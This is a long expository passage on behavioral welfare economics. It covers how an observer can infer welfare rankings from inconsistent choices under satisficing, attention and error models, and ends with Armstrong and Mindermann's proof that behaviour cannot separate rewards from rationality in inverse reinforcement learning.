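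To compare the mechanisms by probability, as Rubinstein and Salant suggest, the observer would also have to assume how often the satisficer's threshold takes each level and how often each error occurs. If these rates can take any value, either mechanism can match any frequencies of the three orderings. If the observer instead assumes that the two possible swaps are equally likely, small errors should produce c, a, b and a, b, c about equally often. A person who displays c, a, b on 200 days and a, b, c on 10 is then probably not making small errors. But the observer's conclusion about a and c now depends on the assumption that the swaps are equally likely.

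### Pooling the models that survive

Rubinstein and Salant address this dependence on the assumed mechanism by pooling the candidate orderings from every conjecture that the data don't refute. If one of the conjectures is right, the pool will contain the true ordering.

An observer of the Monday and Friday choices might consider rational choice, satisficing with perfect recall in either direction, and small assessment errors. The data refute rational choice. The other conjectures together allow two rankings, c over a over b and a over c over b, so the observer still knows that b is worst but no longer knows whether a or c is best.

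When an observer pools several conjectures, a comparison survives only if it holds under every remaining conjecture. Suppose the observer is certain that the person satisfices, but doesn't know whether they have recall or in what order they consider the options. Perfect recall allows the orderings c, a, b and a, c, b. Without recall, considering b, then a, then c adds a, b, c, and considering b, then c, then a adds c, b, a. These four orderings don't agree about any pair, so the observer can't conclude that b is worse than a, or that b is worse than c, even though the person never chose b when another option was available. If the observer also allowed for limited attention, all six orderings would be possible again.

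Pooling limited attention with overwhelming choice has a similar result for the four choices from x, y and z. Each mechanism alone leaves three possible orderings, which agree on the ranking of one pair. Together they leave five of the six possible orderings, which don't all agree on any pair. The ordering z, x, y is on both lists, but that is not a good reason to pick it, because if limited attention is the right mechanism, the true ordering could just as well be x, y, z, which overwhelming choice excludes.

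In *On the Welfare (Ir)Relevance of Two-Stage Models*, Freer and Nosratabadi consider an observer who believes that people narrow down the menu before choosing but doesn't know how they do it. For each student in the payment-plan experiment, they count the plans that the assumed model could rank above another plan. Under rational choice, these are all the plans the student ever chose, about five of the ten for the median student. For the broad class of models that includes limited attention, overwhelming choice and shortlisting, the median is two.

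Among students who violated WARP at least once, the typical number of plans is about four for the broad class as a whole, and about three for limited attention, overwhelming choice and the general form of shortlisting. These figures are upper limits. A plan that counts towards them might not be ranked above anything under a particular model, and two models might rank it above different plans.

### Weighing the frames instead

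Pooling often leaves the observer without an answer, but a policymaker may still have to choose between a and c. Naik and Reck (2024), in *Intrapersonal Utility Comparisons as Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, study a policymaker who knows how a person would choose in each frame but is unsure which frame reveals the person's true preferences. They assume that one of the frames does.

If every frame favours the same option, the policymaker should favour it too. If the frames disagree, the policymaker can give each one a weight and compare weighted averages:

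w(x) = Σ ψ(θ) u(x, θ),

where u(x, θ) is how good option x is for the person if frame θ reveals their true preferences, and ψ(θ) is the weight on that frame. The weight can be a probability or a moral judgement about how much that view of the person's welfare should count.

Suppose that c is worth 10 and a is worth 8 if Monday's choices reflect true preferences, and that c is worth 2 and a is worth 10 if Friday's do. A policymaker who is 75% sure that Monday's choices reflect true preferences should still choose a, because its expected value is 8.5 and c's is 8. Option c has the higher expected value only if the policymaker is more than 80% sure about Monday's choices.

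A policymaker who can't settle on one set of weights can choose the option whose lowest average across a range of weights is highest. If the weight on Monday could be anything from 50% to 90%, the lowest average is 8.2 for a and 6 for c, so the cautious choice is a. Naik and Reck derive this rule by assuming that the policymaker prefers to hedge when the right weights are unknown. In their analysis of default options, hedging favours the default that the person would choose if opting out were costless. An extreme default can look attractive if reluctance to opt out is a bias, but it is not robust if the reluctance might reflect a real preference.

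The example works only because it gives numbers for how much better one option is than another, on the same scale for both days. A displayed ordering contains no such numbers. Naik and Reck examine when sums of money could supply them, but do not claim to have solved the problem of comparison.

Naik and Reck's policymaker also faces less uncertainty than an observer who doesn't know the mechanism. In the party example, small assessment errors imply that both reports were distorted, so neither reveals the true ranking. The policymaker could allow for this possibility only by adding a frame in which the person was never observed. They also leave out limited attention, because a person who overlooks options may choose inconsistently within a single frame.

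### Dresses and ponchos

*Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* measures how many explanations remain for real choices. Akgün and Gerasimou used data from two online experiments that Paola Manzini ran with members of Ravelry, a social network for knitters. In one, 277 people chose from all 11 menus that can be made from four knitted dresses. In the other, 336 people chose from 16 menus made from five ponchos, which included every menu of two, four or five ponchos but none of three. Everyone was rewarded with a knitting pattern, and some also received yarn.

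Rational choice fitted the choices of 195 people in the dress experiment and 169 in the poncho experiment. Akgün and Gerasimou tested the other models on the remaining people, 82 and 167 respectively, and on 10,000 simulated people per experiment who chose at random. The table shows the share of people whose choices each model explained perfectly.

| Model | Dresses: people | Dresses: random | Ponchos: people | Ponchos: random |
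|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited attention | 91.5% | 36.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Overwhelming choice | 62.2% | 34.7% | 62.3% | 20.9% |
| Shortlisting, general form | 4.9% | 1.2% | 9.6% | 0.3% |
| Shortlisting, transitive relations | 4.9% | 0.8% | 9.0% | 0.2% |

Limited attention has the best fit in both experiments, but its fit in the poncho experiment is not evidence for the model, which would have fitted any choices. The model restricts how the consideration set changes when the menu loses one option. Participants chose from menus of four ponchos and menus of two, but never from menus of three, so any choices can be reconciled with the model by assuming suitable consideration sets for the missing menus.

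Akgün and Gerasimou score the models in two ways that allow for this. Subtracting the share of random choosers a model explains from the share of people it explains ranks limited attention first for dresses and overwhelming choice first for ponchos. Dividing the share of people by the share of random choosers ranks transitive shortlisting first in both experiments, although that model explains fewer than one person in ten. The mechanism an observer selects by fit therefore depends on how they measure fit.

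They also list the instances of each model that perfectly fit each person's choices, as they did for the four choices from x, y and z. Since there are so many, they keep only those closest to rational choice. When two instances of an attention model have the same preference, they drop one if the person considers all the same options and more under the other. For shortlisting, they favour relations that rank more pairs. The table shows the average number of instances per person, among people whose choices fit the model.

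| Model | Dresses, all instances | Dresses, after refinement | Ponchos, after refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited attention | 1,932 | 8 | 79 |
| Overwhelming choice | 664 | 11 | 53 |
| Shortlisting, general form | 768 | 32 | 640 |
| Shortlisting, transitive relations | 24 | 4 | 32 |

They did not list every instance for the ponchos, but one person's choices alone fitted nearly 351,000 instances of limited attention.

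These counts overstate the disagreement about preferences. Four dresses can be ranked in 24 ways, so most of the 1,932 instances repeat a ranking with a different account of what the person noticed. For the attention models, the refinement compares only instances that share a preference, so it never removes a ranking from the candidate set. The drop from 1,932 to 8 therefore adds no knowledge about what people prefer, but it does show that limited attention leaves at most eight of the 24 rankings for the average person. For two people, a single instance remained, so their whole ranking is known if limited attention is correct. For the ponchos, the limit is much weaker, at 79 of 120 rankings.

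Akgün and Gerasimou compare these results with approximate rational choice, which looks for the ranking that requires changing the fewest of a person's choices. This method left an average of 1.5 rankings per person for the dresses and 1.6 for the ponchos, with a median of one for both. Nearly all of these rankings required changing only one or two choices. For 68% of people in the dress experiment and 80% in the poncho experiment, the approximate fit was closer than random choice would plausibly produce. None of the perfect fits under limited attention or overwhelming choice passed the same test.

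These results favour treating many of these people as maximisers who occasionally slip. But the rankings are nearly unique partly because approximate rational choice keeps only those that require the fewest slips, whereas the other models keep every instance that fits. If one ranking explains someone's choices with one slip and another explains them with two, the method keeps only the first, even though people sometimes slip twice.

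## Whether welfare judgements should rest on a model of mistakes

Whether the Monday and Friday chooser is better off with a or with c depends on the mechanism the observer assumes, and the data often can't show which mechanism is right. Some economists conclude that the observer should not assume any mechanism. In papers published in 2007 and 2009, Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel instead rank one option above another only if the person's behaviour consistently favours it, and they leave every other comparison open.

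*Behavioral Welfare Economics* (2009) argues that anyone who explains inconsistent choices by a person's hidden objectives has to make assumptions about those objectives and how they lead to choices, and that these assumptions may be impossible to verify. Bernheim and Rangel avoid them by defining welfare directly in terms of choice.

### The Pareto relation

Rubinstein and Salant call Bernheim and Rangel's ranking the Pareto relation. Economists use the Pareto criterion to compare outcomes for a group, and rank one outcome above another if every member prefers it. In this case, the orderings that one person displays take the place of the members. Option a ranks above option b if

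a ≻_f b for every ordering ≻_f in Λ.

For the Monday and Friday chooser, a and c both rank above b, but a and c are unranked.

An additional ordering can break a unanimous record but can't create one, so the Pareto relation becomes coarser as the data grow. With a fixed distortion function, an additional ordering can only remove candidates, and the candidates that remain may agree about more pairs. The party example shows both effects:

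| Reports so far | Pareto relation | Identified if assessment errors are small |
|---|---|---|
| L, C, R | L above C, L above R, C above R | L above R |
| L, C, R and C, R, L | C above R | C above L, C above R, L above R |

If a third report were R, C, L, the Pareto relation would rank nothing, and small errors could no longer explain the reports.

Bernheim and Rangel's relation ranks a above b if the person never chooses b when a is available. If the choices in each frame fit an ordering, this is the same as the Pareto relation, because someone who ranks b above a in some frame would choose b from {a, b} in that frame.

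The definition also covers people whose choices conflict within a single frame. One example is the set of four choices used earlier to compare the attention models: x from {x, y}, y from {y, z}, z from {x, z} and x from {x, y, z}. The person never takes y when x is available and never takes z when y is available, so x ranks above y and y above z. But x and z are unranked, because the person takes z from {x, z} and x from {x, y, z}. The only complete ordering that agrees with both comparisons is x, y, z, which the overwhelming choice model rules out, as shown earlier.

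In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2016), Bernheim proves that no other relation has all three of these properties:

1. It contains no cycles.
2. It ranks x above y if the person never chooses y when x is available.
3. If the person chooses x from a menu, it ranks nothing else on that menu above x.

Property 2 requires the relation to contain every comparison that Bernheim and Rangel make. It can't contain any others, because if it ranked x above y although the person sometimes chose y when x was available, it would violate property 3. Bernheim and Rangel's relation also has no cycles, provided the observer has seen a choice from every menu. If it had a cycle, then whatever the person chose from the menu of options in that cycle, another option on the menu would rank above it, which contradicts the definition.

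Property 3 rules out concluding that someone sometimes chooses the worse option, which is the kind of conclusion Rubinstein and Salant want to draw. Bernheim defends the property by arguing that the observer should remove identifiable mistakes before ranking anything. The theorem therefore shows what follows from choices the observer has found no reason to discard, not that people's choices are correct.

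### When every report may be wrong about the same pair

Rubinstein and Salant give an example in which the Pareto relation and a model of mistakes rank the same two options in opposite ways. A person ranks four options as c, b, a, d on one occasion and as d, b, a, c on another. Option b is above a both times, but the two rankings order every other pair differently, so b above a is the only comparison in the Pareto relation.

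Now suppose the person makes the large mistakes described by D_M, so that when they reverse two options, they also reverse the order of all the options truly between them. Every report they could give then comes from dividing the welfare ordering into consecutive blocks and reversing the order within each block.

To see why, suppose that the option at the top of a report is truly the kth best. It has overtaken the k − 1 better options, so the rule requires all k options to appear in reverse order. No worse option can appear among them, because it would have overtaken a better option without overtaking the one at the top. The k best options therefore fill the first k places in reverse order, and the same argument applies to the rest of the report.

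There are eight ways to divide four options into consecutive blocks. Reversing the same blocks a second time restores the original ordering, so we can find the possible welfare orderings by dividing each report in all eight ways and reversing the blocks.

| Block sizes | Could produce c, b, a, d | Could produce d, b, a, c |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | c, b, a, d | d, b, a, c |
| 2, 1, 1 | b, c, a, d | b, d, a, c |
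| 1, 2, 1 | **c, a, b, d** | **d, a, b, c** |
| 1, 1, 2 | c, b, d, a | d, b, c, a |
| 2, 2 | b, c, d, a | b, d, c, a |
| 3, 1 | a, b, c, d | a, b, d, c |
| 1, 3 | c, d, a, b | d, c, a, b |
| 4 | **d, a, b, c** | **c, a, b, d** |

Only the orderings c, a, b, d and d, a, b, c appear in both columns. The only pairwise ranking they have in common is a above b.

The reports disagree about c and d, so c and d must be reversed in one of them. If the welfare ordering were c, b, a, d, reversing c and d would also have reversed b and a, and the second report would have been d, a, b, c. But the person put b above a in that report too, so the welfare ordering can't be c, b, a, d.

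Suppose 1 means "best" on a survey form, but a respondent thinks it means "worst". Their report reverses their whole ranking, so if it puts b above a, they actually prefer a. An observer who counts this report as support for b will draw the wrong conclusion. Agreement between reports is good evidence only if each report is more likely to be right than wrong about the pair. Condorcet's model assumes this, so it favours b. If each comparison is right 60% of the time and the rest of the ranking is held fixed, two reports that both put b above a are 2.25 times as probable when b is better as when a is better.

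The example also shows why we should be wary of what an observer can justify by assuming a mechanism. The two reports differ only in that c and d have traded places. Perhaps somebody swapped their labels, and the person was right about a and b both times. D_M rules this out because it lets the best and worst options trade places only if the middle two do too. If we assume instead that the person sometimes swaps only the best and worst options, the candidates are c, b, a, d and d, b, a, c, which both put b above a. Under either of these, the person gets five of the twelve pairwise comparisons wrong, compared with seven under either D_M candidate.

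Rubinstein and Salant present D_M as an observer's conjecture and give no evidence that people make mistakes this way. Their example proves that a unanimous record can be wrong, but an observer who wants to overrule everything a person has reported about a and b needs strong independent evidence for the mechanism, and the two reports don't provide it.

Bernheim raises a similar concern about an economist who sees that a man never orders salad and theorises that he prefers salad but acts out of habit. If nothing would get the man to choose salad, Bernheim sees no reason to believe that he would be better off with it by his own judgement. Large mistakes are easier to test than this habit. Someone with the welfare ordering c, a, b, d could display eight orderings, four of which put a above b. If the person repeatedly reports b above a, the theory becomes less plausible. But the candidate set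 would not show this, because it does not depend on how often each ordering occurs.

### The case for models

Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Welfare economics and bounded rationality*, compare welfare economics with and without models of choice and argue for using models. As Grüne-Yanoff, Marchionni and Moscati (2014), in *Introduction*, summarise their position, economists should explicitly model the thinking that may have produced a person's choices. In one of Manzini and Mariotti's models, people sort the options into categories, choose a category, and then choose an option within it. Someone might decide to eat Mexican food and then pick their favourite Mexican restaurant.

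Suppose this person looks only at Mexican restaurants whenever one is open, but would enjoy a certain Italian restaurant more. They never choose the Italian restaurant when a Mexican one is open, so Bernheim and Rangel's relation ranks every Mexican restaurant above it. An observer who models the two stages can avoid this conclusion, because the person may never have compared the Italian restaurant with the Mexican ones.

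A model can also be tested. Manzini and Mariotti derive a consistency condition that anyone who chooses by category must satisfy, and an experiment can show whether people violate it. Bernheim and Rangel's relation is not based on a claim about how people choose, so a failed prediction can't show that it is the wrong way to judge welfare.

Grüne-Yanoff and colleagues report three problems that Manzini and Mariotti acknowledge:

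- Different models may imply exactly the same choices.
- Economists may agree on a model but disagree about what its parts mean.
- Even when they agree on the meaning, more than one version of the parts may fit the choices.

Manzini and Mariotti would give priority to choices but also use other evidence, such as physiological measurements and what people say about their thinking, to decide between plausible models. Rees-Jones (2024) observes in *Behavioral Incentive Compatibility and Empirically Informed Welfare Analysis* that researchers increasingly model both people's welfare and the forces that lead them to unwise decisions.

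### Bernheim's revised position

Bernheim considers similar problems in his 2016 paper and is less confident that economists will solve them. He illustrates the disagreement about meaning with a model in which each option has two scores, s and u. The person takes the option with the highest s among those whose u is above a threshold. If u measures how good an option is and s how noticeable it is, the person satisfices. If u measures how noticeable an option is and s how good it is, the person chooses the best of the options they notice. Both interpretations predict the same choices, but they can lead to opposite welfare judgements. For example, one option might score 9 on s and 5 on u, and another 4 on s and 8 on u. If both pass the threshold, the person takes the first, which is the worse option if u measures welfare and the better one if s does.

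He also doubts that evidence will eliminate many models. When an experiment contradicts one, its supporters can say that something else affected behaviour in that setting, or adjust the model.

Bernheim doesn't reject models of mistakes altogether. In his revised framework, an observer first decides which choices deserve deference, and then applies the relation that he and Rangel proposed to those choices. A choice is a mistake if it meets two conditions:

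1. The person misunderstood the options or their consequences, given the information they had.
2. They would have chosen another available option without the misunderstanding.

In his example, a woman has seen that a red box contains apples and a yellow box contains pears. She later misremembers and takes the yellow box because she thinks it contains bananas. If she would take the red box after looking inside both again, her original choice was a mistake. An observer can establish this without knowing that she expected bananas or having a complete model of her memory.

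Another of Bernheim's examples describes the same investment in two ways. The first description is $10 growing at 6% a day, compounded for 15 days, and the second is $24 in 15 days, which is the same amount to the nearest dollar. Suppose a man would pay up to $15 under the first description and $18 under the second. If he understands compound interest, the observer has no reason to discard either figure and can say only that the investment is worth between $15 and $18 to him. If he fails a test on compound interest, the observer can discard the first figure and value the investment at $18.

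Bernheim sets a high standard for discarding choices. Chetty, Looney and Kroft found in 2009 that people bought less when shops displayed prices including tax than when shops added the tax at the till. They treated the purchases made without the tax on display as mistakes. Bernheim objects that shoppers in their own survey knew about the tax, and that displaying it may have changed how people felt about paying, for instance by making them think about giving money to the government. To show that the purchases were mistakes, the researchers would need evidence that shoppers failed to take the tax into account when they bought.

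This framework can reproduce Rubinstein and Salant's answer to the Monday and Friday puzzle. If the observer could show that the person chose a on Fridays without considering c, they could discard those choices and rely on Monday's ranking of c above a. For people who choose from lists, Bernheim suggests looking for a format that removes the effect of order. His idea of placing two options on a screen so that neither position has an advantage could help here. He also mentions offering only two options at a time, which would not help because the person's choices from {a, c} already conflict.

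Selecting from the existing data can't reproduce the surprising conclusion in the four-option example, because the person never ranks a above b. Bernheim would look for a new setting where the suspected distortion does not occur. If the person ranked a above b there, Bernheim could accept the conclusion too.

The remaining choices may still conflict so much that the observer learns little. Bernheim accepts this because he would rather admit ignorance than resolve a conflict without evidence. In a study of default contributions to 401(k) pension plans, however, he and two colleagues found that different views about which choices to respect led to similar welfare conclusions. On average, employees behaved as if opting out of the default were very costly, and the views differed over whether to count this cost in full. This difference had little effect because only people who opt out incur the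 cost, and for them it was much lower than average.

The Pareto relation can be wrong, though it may be less ambitious than a model of mistakes. A man who always picks whatever makes him least happy chooses consistently, so the relation ranks his options in the wrong order unless the observer finds a reason to discard his choices. To identify mistakes that a person makes every time, Bernheim's framework depends on the same kind of outside evidence as Rubinstein and Salant's.

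### Whether there is a welfare ordering to find

Rubinstein and Salant assume that one complete welfare ordering lies behind a person's inconsistent choices. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise this way of thinking. They use "preference purification" to mean treating inconsistent choices as mistakes and reconstructing what the person would have preferred if they had reasoned correctly. They argue that economists who do this imagine a rational agent inside each person, surrounded by a psychological shell that distorts the agent's choices, and that nothing in psychology supports this picture.

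One of their examples is an experiment that Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler published in 1990. The experimenters gave some students coffee mugs and asked at what prices they would sell them back. They asked other students to choose between a mug and various sums of money. Both groups could leave with either a mug or money, but the median value was $7.12 for the sellers and $3.12 for the choosers. The usual explanation is that losing something has more psychological impact than gaining it. This accounts for the gap without implying that either figure is correct, or that a correct figure exists.

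Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are mistakes. If energy companies sell the same electricity at different prices, we can assume that customers would rather pay less, so a customer who picks a more expensive tariff has probably made an error. We can judge that choice against an objective ranking of the tariffs by price, but there is no such ranking for an apple and a chocolate bar.

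Sugden developed the criticism in a 2018 book. *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* (Thoma 2021) attributes two main arguments to him. The first is that the psychology of attention explains each of a person's conflicting choices in the same way, so assuming a hidden capacity for consistent preference adds nothing to the explanation. The second is that even a perfectly rational and well-informed person might choose differently in different contexts. Many choices involve a trade-off between things like taste, health and cost, and a person's desires may not determine exactly how much weight each should get.

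If the options are snacks, the Monday and Friday data could come from someone who cares about taste and health but has no settled view of their relative importance.

| Snack | Taste | Health | Value if taste gets 40% of the weight | Value if taste gets 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 1 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c | 1 | 3 | 2.2 | 1.8 |

If taste gets 40% of the weight on Mondays and 60% on Fridays, the person ranks the snacks c, a, b on Mondays and a, c, b on Fridays. If neither weighting is more correct, it is indeterminate whether a or c is better for the person. An observer who assumes alphabetical satisficing will still conclude that c is better, and the person's choices will never contradict this. The Pareto relation correctly ranks b worst and leaves a and c unranked.

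Bernheim also rejects the idea that people carry a complete set of preferences in their heads. He thinks they weigh the different aspects of their experience only when they have to choose or answer a question, and that the weights may depend on the context. Thoma uses this view to defend Bernheim and Rangel against Sugden. She argues that economists should judge welfare by people's underlying desires for things like taste and health. When someone's choices conflict and there is no clear evidence of a mistake, each choice may reflect an acceptable way of weighing those desires. If someone always chooses one option over another, that option probably serves their desires better on any acceptable weighting.

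Thoma is less favourable to economists who reconstruct a complete ordering. If they claim that the ordering already exists in the person's mind, they have to say that people act against their own judgement whenever they choose inconsistently, which is implausible. If they mean only that the person would have this ordering under ideal conditions, it may have little to do with what the person wants now. Someone who knew everything might have no wish to read, but that doesn't tell us whether reading is good for a curious person today. Ideal reasoning that starts from the person's present desires would avoid this problem, but it might not lead to a single ordering.

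One could reply that a perfectly rational person would settle on a single ordering of the options, because other people could exploit inconsistent choices. Thoma answers that the person might choose that ordering arbitrarily. This would not make the real person's desires any more precise, so the ordering would not show what is better for them.

Others have defended preference purification. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends it by appeal to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together rather than how the person reasons. On this account, an economist can ask which preferences would be coherent without claiming that a rational agent inside the person already holds them. The philosopher Daniel Hausman has endorsed purified preferences as a way to measure welfare, but has expressed serious reservations about nudges. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016)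 acknowledge in their reply to him, *‘On the Econ within’*, that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they criticise.

The objection also affects some of Rubinstein and Salant's mechanisms more than others. A satisficer with perfect recall uses their own ranking whenever no option is good enough, so if this mechanism is correct, the ranking helps to explain what they do on Mondays. But in the party example, the observer infers the ranking Centre, Left, Right, which the respondent never reported. If people work out their views only when someone asks, there is little reason to think this ranking existed before the observer calculated it.

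Rubinstein and Salant's method can refute explanations that assume a complete welfare ordering even if the person has none, but any ranking it yields holds only if the person has one. Without evidence of such an ordering, a cautious observer could act only on comparisons that appear in both the Pareto relation and every candidate ordering. For the Monday and Friday chooser, those comparisons place a and c above b. In the party example, the only such comparison places Centre above Right, and in the four-option example there are none.

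### Whether frames affect welfare

Rubinstein and Salant also assume that frames, the circumstances which change a person's choices, don't affect that person's welfare. Patricio Dalton and Sayantan Ghosal argue in *Decisions with Endogenous Frames* (2012) that frames can matter for welfare, even if people take them as given when they choose.

An aspiration threshold may be an example. In the satisficing model, the threshold affects which option a person takes but not how good that option is for them. Yet a man who sells his house for $16,000 may be delighted if he hoped for $15,000 and disappointed if he hoped for $20,000. If his feelings about the sale are part of his welfare, the outcome includes both the price and what he hoped for.

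Bernheim illustrates a similar difficulty with a man who orders lunch a week ahead. Whether he asks for a sandwich or a salad may depend on whether he is hungry when he orders. An economist would normally treat the time of ordering as a frame. But the man might also care about what he orders and when, apart from what he eats. If so, his choices wouldn't reveal which lunch is better for him when somebody else does the ordering. Bernheim recommends assuming that people don't care about the experience of choosing, except as it affects what they get. His reason is practical, since choices can't otherwise guide a policymaker directly, and it doesn't show that the assumption is true.

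If frames do affect welfare, the observer has to rank combinations of an option and a frame. The Monday and Friday chooser faces six combinations, such as c on a Monday or a on a Friday. Even if no choice is distorted, the choices only rank the three Monday combinations against each other and the three Friday combinations against each other. There are 20 ways to merge two rankings of three into one ranking of six, and the data fit all of them. The observer therefore can't tell whether the person would be better off with c on a Monday or a on a Friday. This is a serious problem for a policymaker who wants to choose the frame, because that requires comparing combinations across frames.

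The method can still help if the policymaker takes the frame as given, but the observer has to analyse each frame separately. In the Monday and Friday puzzle, the observer who assumed alphabetical satisficing needed Monday's choices to rule out the ordering a, c, b, which Friday's choices alone allow. That step works only if the same welfare ordering applies on both days. Without that assumption, the observer can recommend c on Mondays, but on Fridays can say only that b is the worst option.

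## Why behaviour alone cannot reveal both values and rationality

A man who always picks whatever makes him least happy behaves exactly like someone with the opposite tastes who always picks the best option, so no one can tell the two apart from their choices alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this for computer systems designed to learn what people want by watching them.

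Engineers call this task inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which scores everything a system might do, and the system learns to score highly. In the inverse task, the system infers the reward function from a person's behaviour. Designers usually assume that the person acts optimally, or nearly optimally with random mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what the system can infer when the person's degree of rationality is unknown.

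### Rewards, planners and policies

Their model has three parts:

- The reward function R gives a number between −1 and 1 to every action in every situation, or state. It represents what the person wants.
- The policy π lists what the person does in every state.
- The planner p turns a reward function into a policy, so that p(R) = π. It includes all the person's biases and limitations.

For the Monday and Friday chooser, a state consists of a menu and a day, and the policy is the table of choices. The planner corresponds to a distortion function, but it maps each reward function to exactly one policy, while D(≻) may contain several orderings.

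Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the person's whole policy π, including what the person would do in states that never arise. A planner p maps a reward function R to a policy, and the pair (p, R) is compatible with π if p(R) = π. By their Theorem 1, for every policy and every reward function, there is a planner that makes the pair compatible with the policy.

Suppose a planner p returns the policy π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π for every reward function R, so observing π alone cannot reveal which R the agent has.

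The second part of the theorem, which follows directly from the definitions, is that if a planner can produce π at all, some reward function makes it do so. Behaviour therefore rules out no reward function, and the only planners it rules out are those that could never produce it.

Other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are less serious. Doubling every reward changes neither the optimal choices nor the ranking of the options, so nothing important is lost. If the person has never faced a choice that would separate two reward functions, an observer can sometimes find out which is right by watching them in new environments. New environments don't help here, because the observer in the theorem already knows what the person would do in every situation.

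### The cost of acting on the wrong reward function

Suppose a system has to act for someone without knowing their reward function. Let V(π, R) be the total reward that the policy π can expect to earn under R. The regret of π is the amount by which it falls short of the best policy:

Reg(π, R) = max V(π′, R) − V(π, R),

where the maximum is over all policies π′. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a bound that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017. Whatever policy the system follows, some reward function gives it at least half of the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function.

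Let R be the reward function with the largest gap in expected reward between the best and worst policies. The system's regret under R is how far its policy falls below the best one. Changing the sign of every reward turns the worst policy into the best, so the system's regret under −R is how far its policy is above the worst one under R. The two regrets add up to the whole gap, so at least one of them is half the gap or more.

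For example, the system might have to give someone either a or c, where one is worth 1 and the other −1. Choosing wrongly gives a regret of 2. If the system tosses a coin, its expected regret is 1 whichever option is better, and it can't guarantee less. The bound concerns the worst case and doesn't measure how likely that case is. It also applies only while both R and −R remain possible, as they do when the observer knows nothing about the planner.

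### Reversing a distortion function

The first part of Theorem 1 also holds for orderings. For any data set Λ, let D(≻) = Λ for every welfare ordering ≻. Every ordering is then a candidate, just as when D(≻) contains every possible ordering.

One might reply that no sensible observer would assume such a D. But a specific and informative D has a counterpart that is just as informative and leads to the opposite conclusions. Write ≻ʳ for the reverse of ≻, and define

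D⁻(≻) = D(≻ʳ).

Under D⁻, a person with the welfare ordering ≻ displays what a person with the opposite ordering would display under D. An ordering ≻ is a candidate under D⁻ if Λ ⊆ D(≻ʳ), which is exactly the condition for ≻ʳ to be a candidate under D. Reversing the distortion function therefore reverses every candidate. Here are three examples used earlier:

| Data | Assumed mechanism | Candidates under D | Candidates under D⁻ |
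|---|---|---|---|
| Monday and Friday choices | Alphabetical satisficing with perfect recall | c, a, b | b, a, c |
| Two party reports | Small assessment errors | C, L, R | R, L, C |
| c, b, a, d and d, b, a, c | Large mistakes | c, a, b, d; d, a, b, c | d, b, a, c; c, b, a, d |

In the top row, D⁻ describes someone who takes the first option that is bad enough, or the worst one on the menu if none is. On Mondays only c is bad enough. On Fridays both a and c are, and the person takes a because it comes first. This explains all the choices, and it implies that b, which the person never took when anything else was available, is the best option.

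Nobody would believe this account, but the data give no reason to prefer the ordinary one. D and D⁻ fit exactly the same data sets, so any observation that refutes one refutes the other. They always leave the same number of candidates. They also fit the same share of random choosers, so the scores that Akgün and Gerasimou use to compare models can't separate them. If an observer pooled the candidates from both, as Rubinstein and Salant suggest for unrefuted conjectures, the pool would contain the reverse of every ordering in it, and the observer would learn nothing about any pair of options.

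### Requiring that people can express their true ordering

A natural repair is to require that a person can always display their true ordering, even if they often display something else:

≻ ∈ D(≻) for every ≻.

This excludes the reversed form of rational choice, under which people display only the reverse of their welfare ordering. With three or more options, it also excludes the reversed form of small assessment errors. Under that form, someone whose welfare ordering is a, b, c could display c, b, a or an ordering that swaps two neighbours in c, b, a (b, c, a or c, a, b), but never a, b, c.

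The requirement fails to exclude the reversed form of the large-mistakes rule D_M, under which anyone who reverses two options also reverses everything between them. With three options, we can list everything that a person with the welfare ordering a, b, c might display:

| Mechanism | Possible displays |
|---|---|
| D_M | **a, b, c**; b, a, c; a, c, b; c, b, a |
| D_M⁻ | c, b, a; b, c, a; c, a, b; **a, b, c** |

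Both rows contain the true ordering. This holds for any number of options, because D_M always allows a person to reverse the whole ranking, and reversing it twice restores the original.

D_M⁻ could plausibly describe someone who sorts hotels into quality bands and ranks them correctly within each band, but sometimes reverses the order of the bands. If a is alone in the top band and b and c share the lower one, reversing the bands produces the report b, c, a. If all three are in one band, the report is correct. In the four-option example, D_M implies that a is better than b, and D_M⁻ implies the opposite. An observer who assumes only that people can tell the truth cannot choose between the two.

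The repair also rejects at least one reasonable mechanism. As we saw earlier, if an alphabetical satisficer without recall has the welfare ordering c, a, b, its choices can never match that ordering. The repair would therefore exclude a recruiter who can't call earlier candidates back, while allowing somebody who gets whole bands of hotels the wrong way round.

If D gives probabilities, the observer can separate each mechanism from its reversal with a stronger requirement, that a person is always more likely to display their true ordering than its exact reverse. Whenever D satisfies this, D⁻ violates it. Condorcet similarly assumed that voters judge each pair correctly more than half the time. Any set of votes is exactly as probable under one ranking with 60% accuracy as under the reverse ranking with 40% accuracy, so assuming 40% instead of 60% would reverse the most likely ranking. The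 observer can't tell from the votes which figure is correct, so the assumption that people are right more often than wrong has to come from elsewhere.

### Whether the simplest explanation is the right one

When several theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this rule doesn't solve the problem either, though an account of someone who wants good things and pursues them imperfectly might seem simpler than its rivals.

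They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the object. They then identify three compatible pairs that are always easy to describe once the policy is known, and call them degenerate:

| Planner | Reward function | What the pair implies about the person |
|---|---|---|
| Returns π whatever the reward function | 0 for everything | Wants nothing in particular |
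| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action in π, 0 for any other | Never makes a mistake |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action in π, 0 for any other | Always makes the worst choice |

They also consider a flipped version of any compatible pair. For a planner p, let −p be the planner that treats every reward function as if its signs were reversed, so −p(R) = p(−R). The pair (−p, −R) then produces the same policy as (p, R), because the two changes of sign cancel:

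−p(−R) = p(R) = π.

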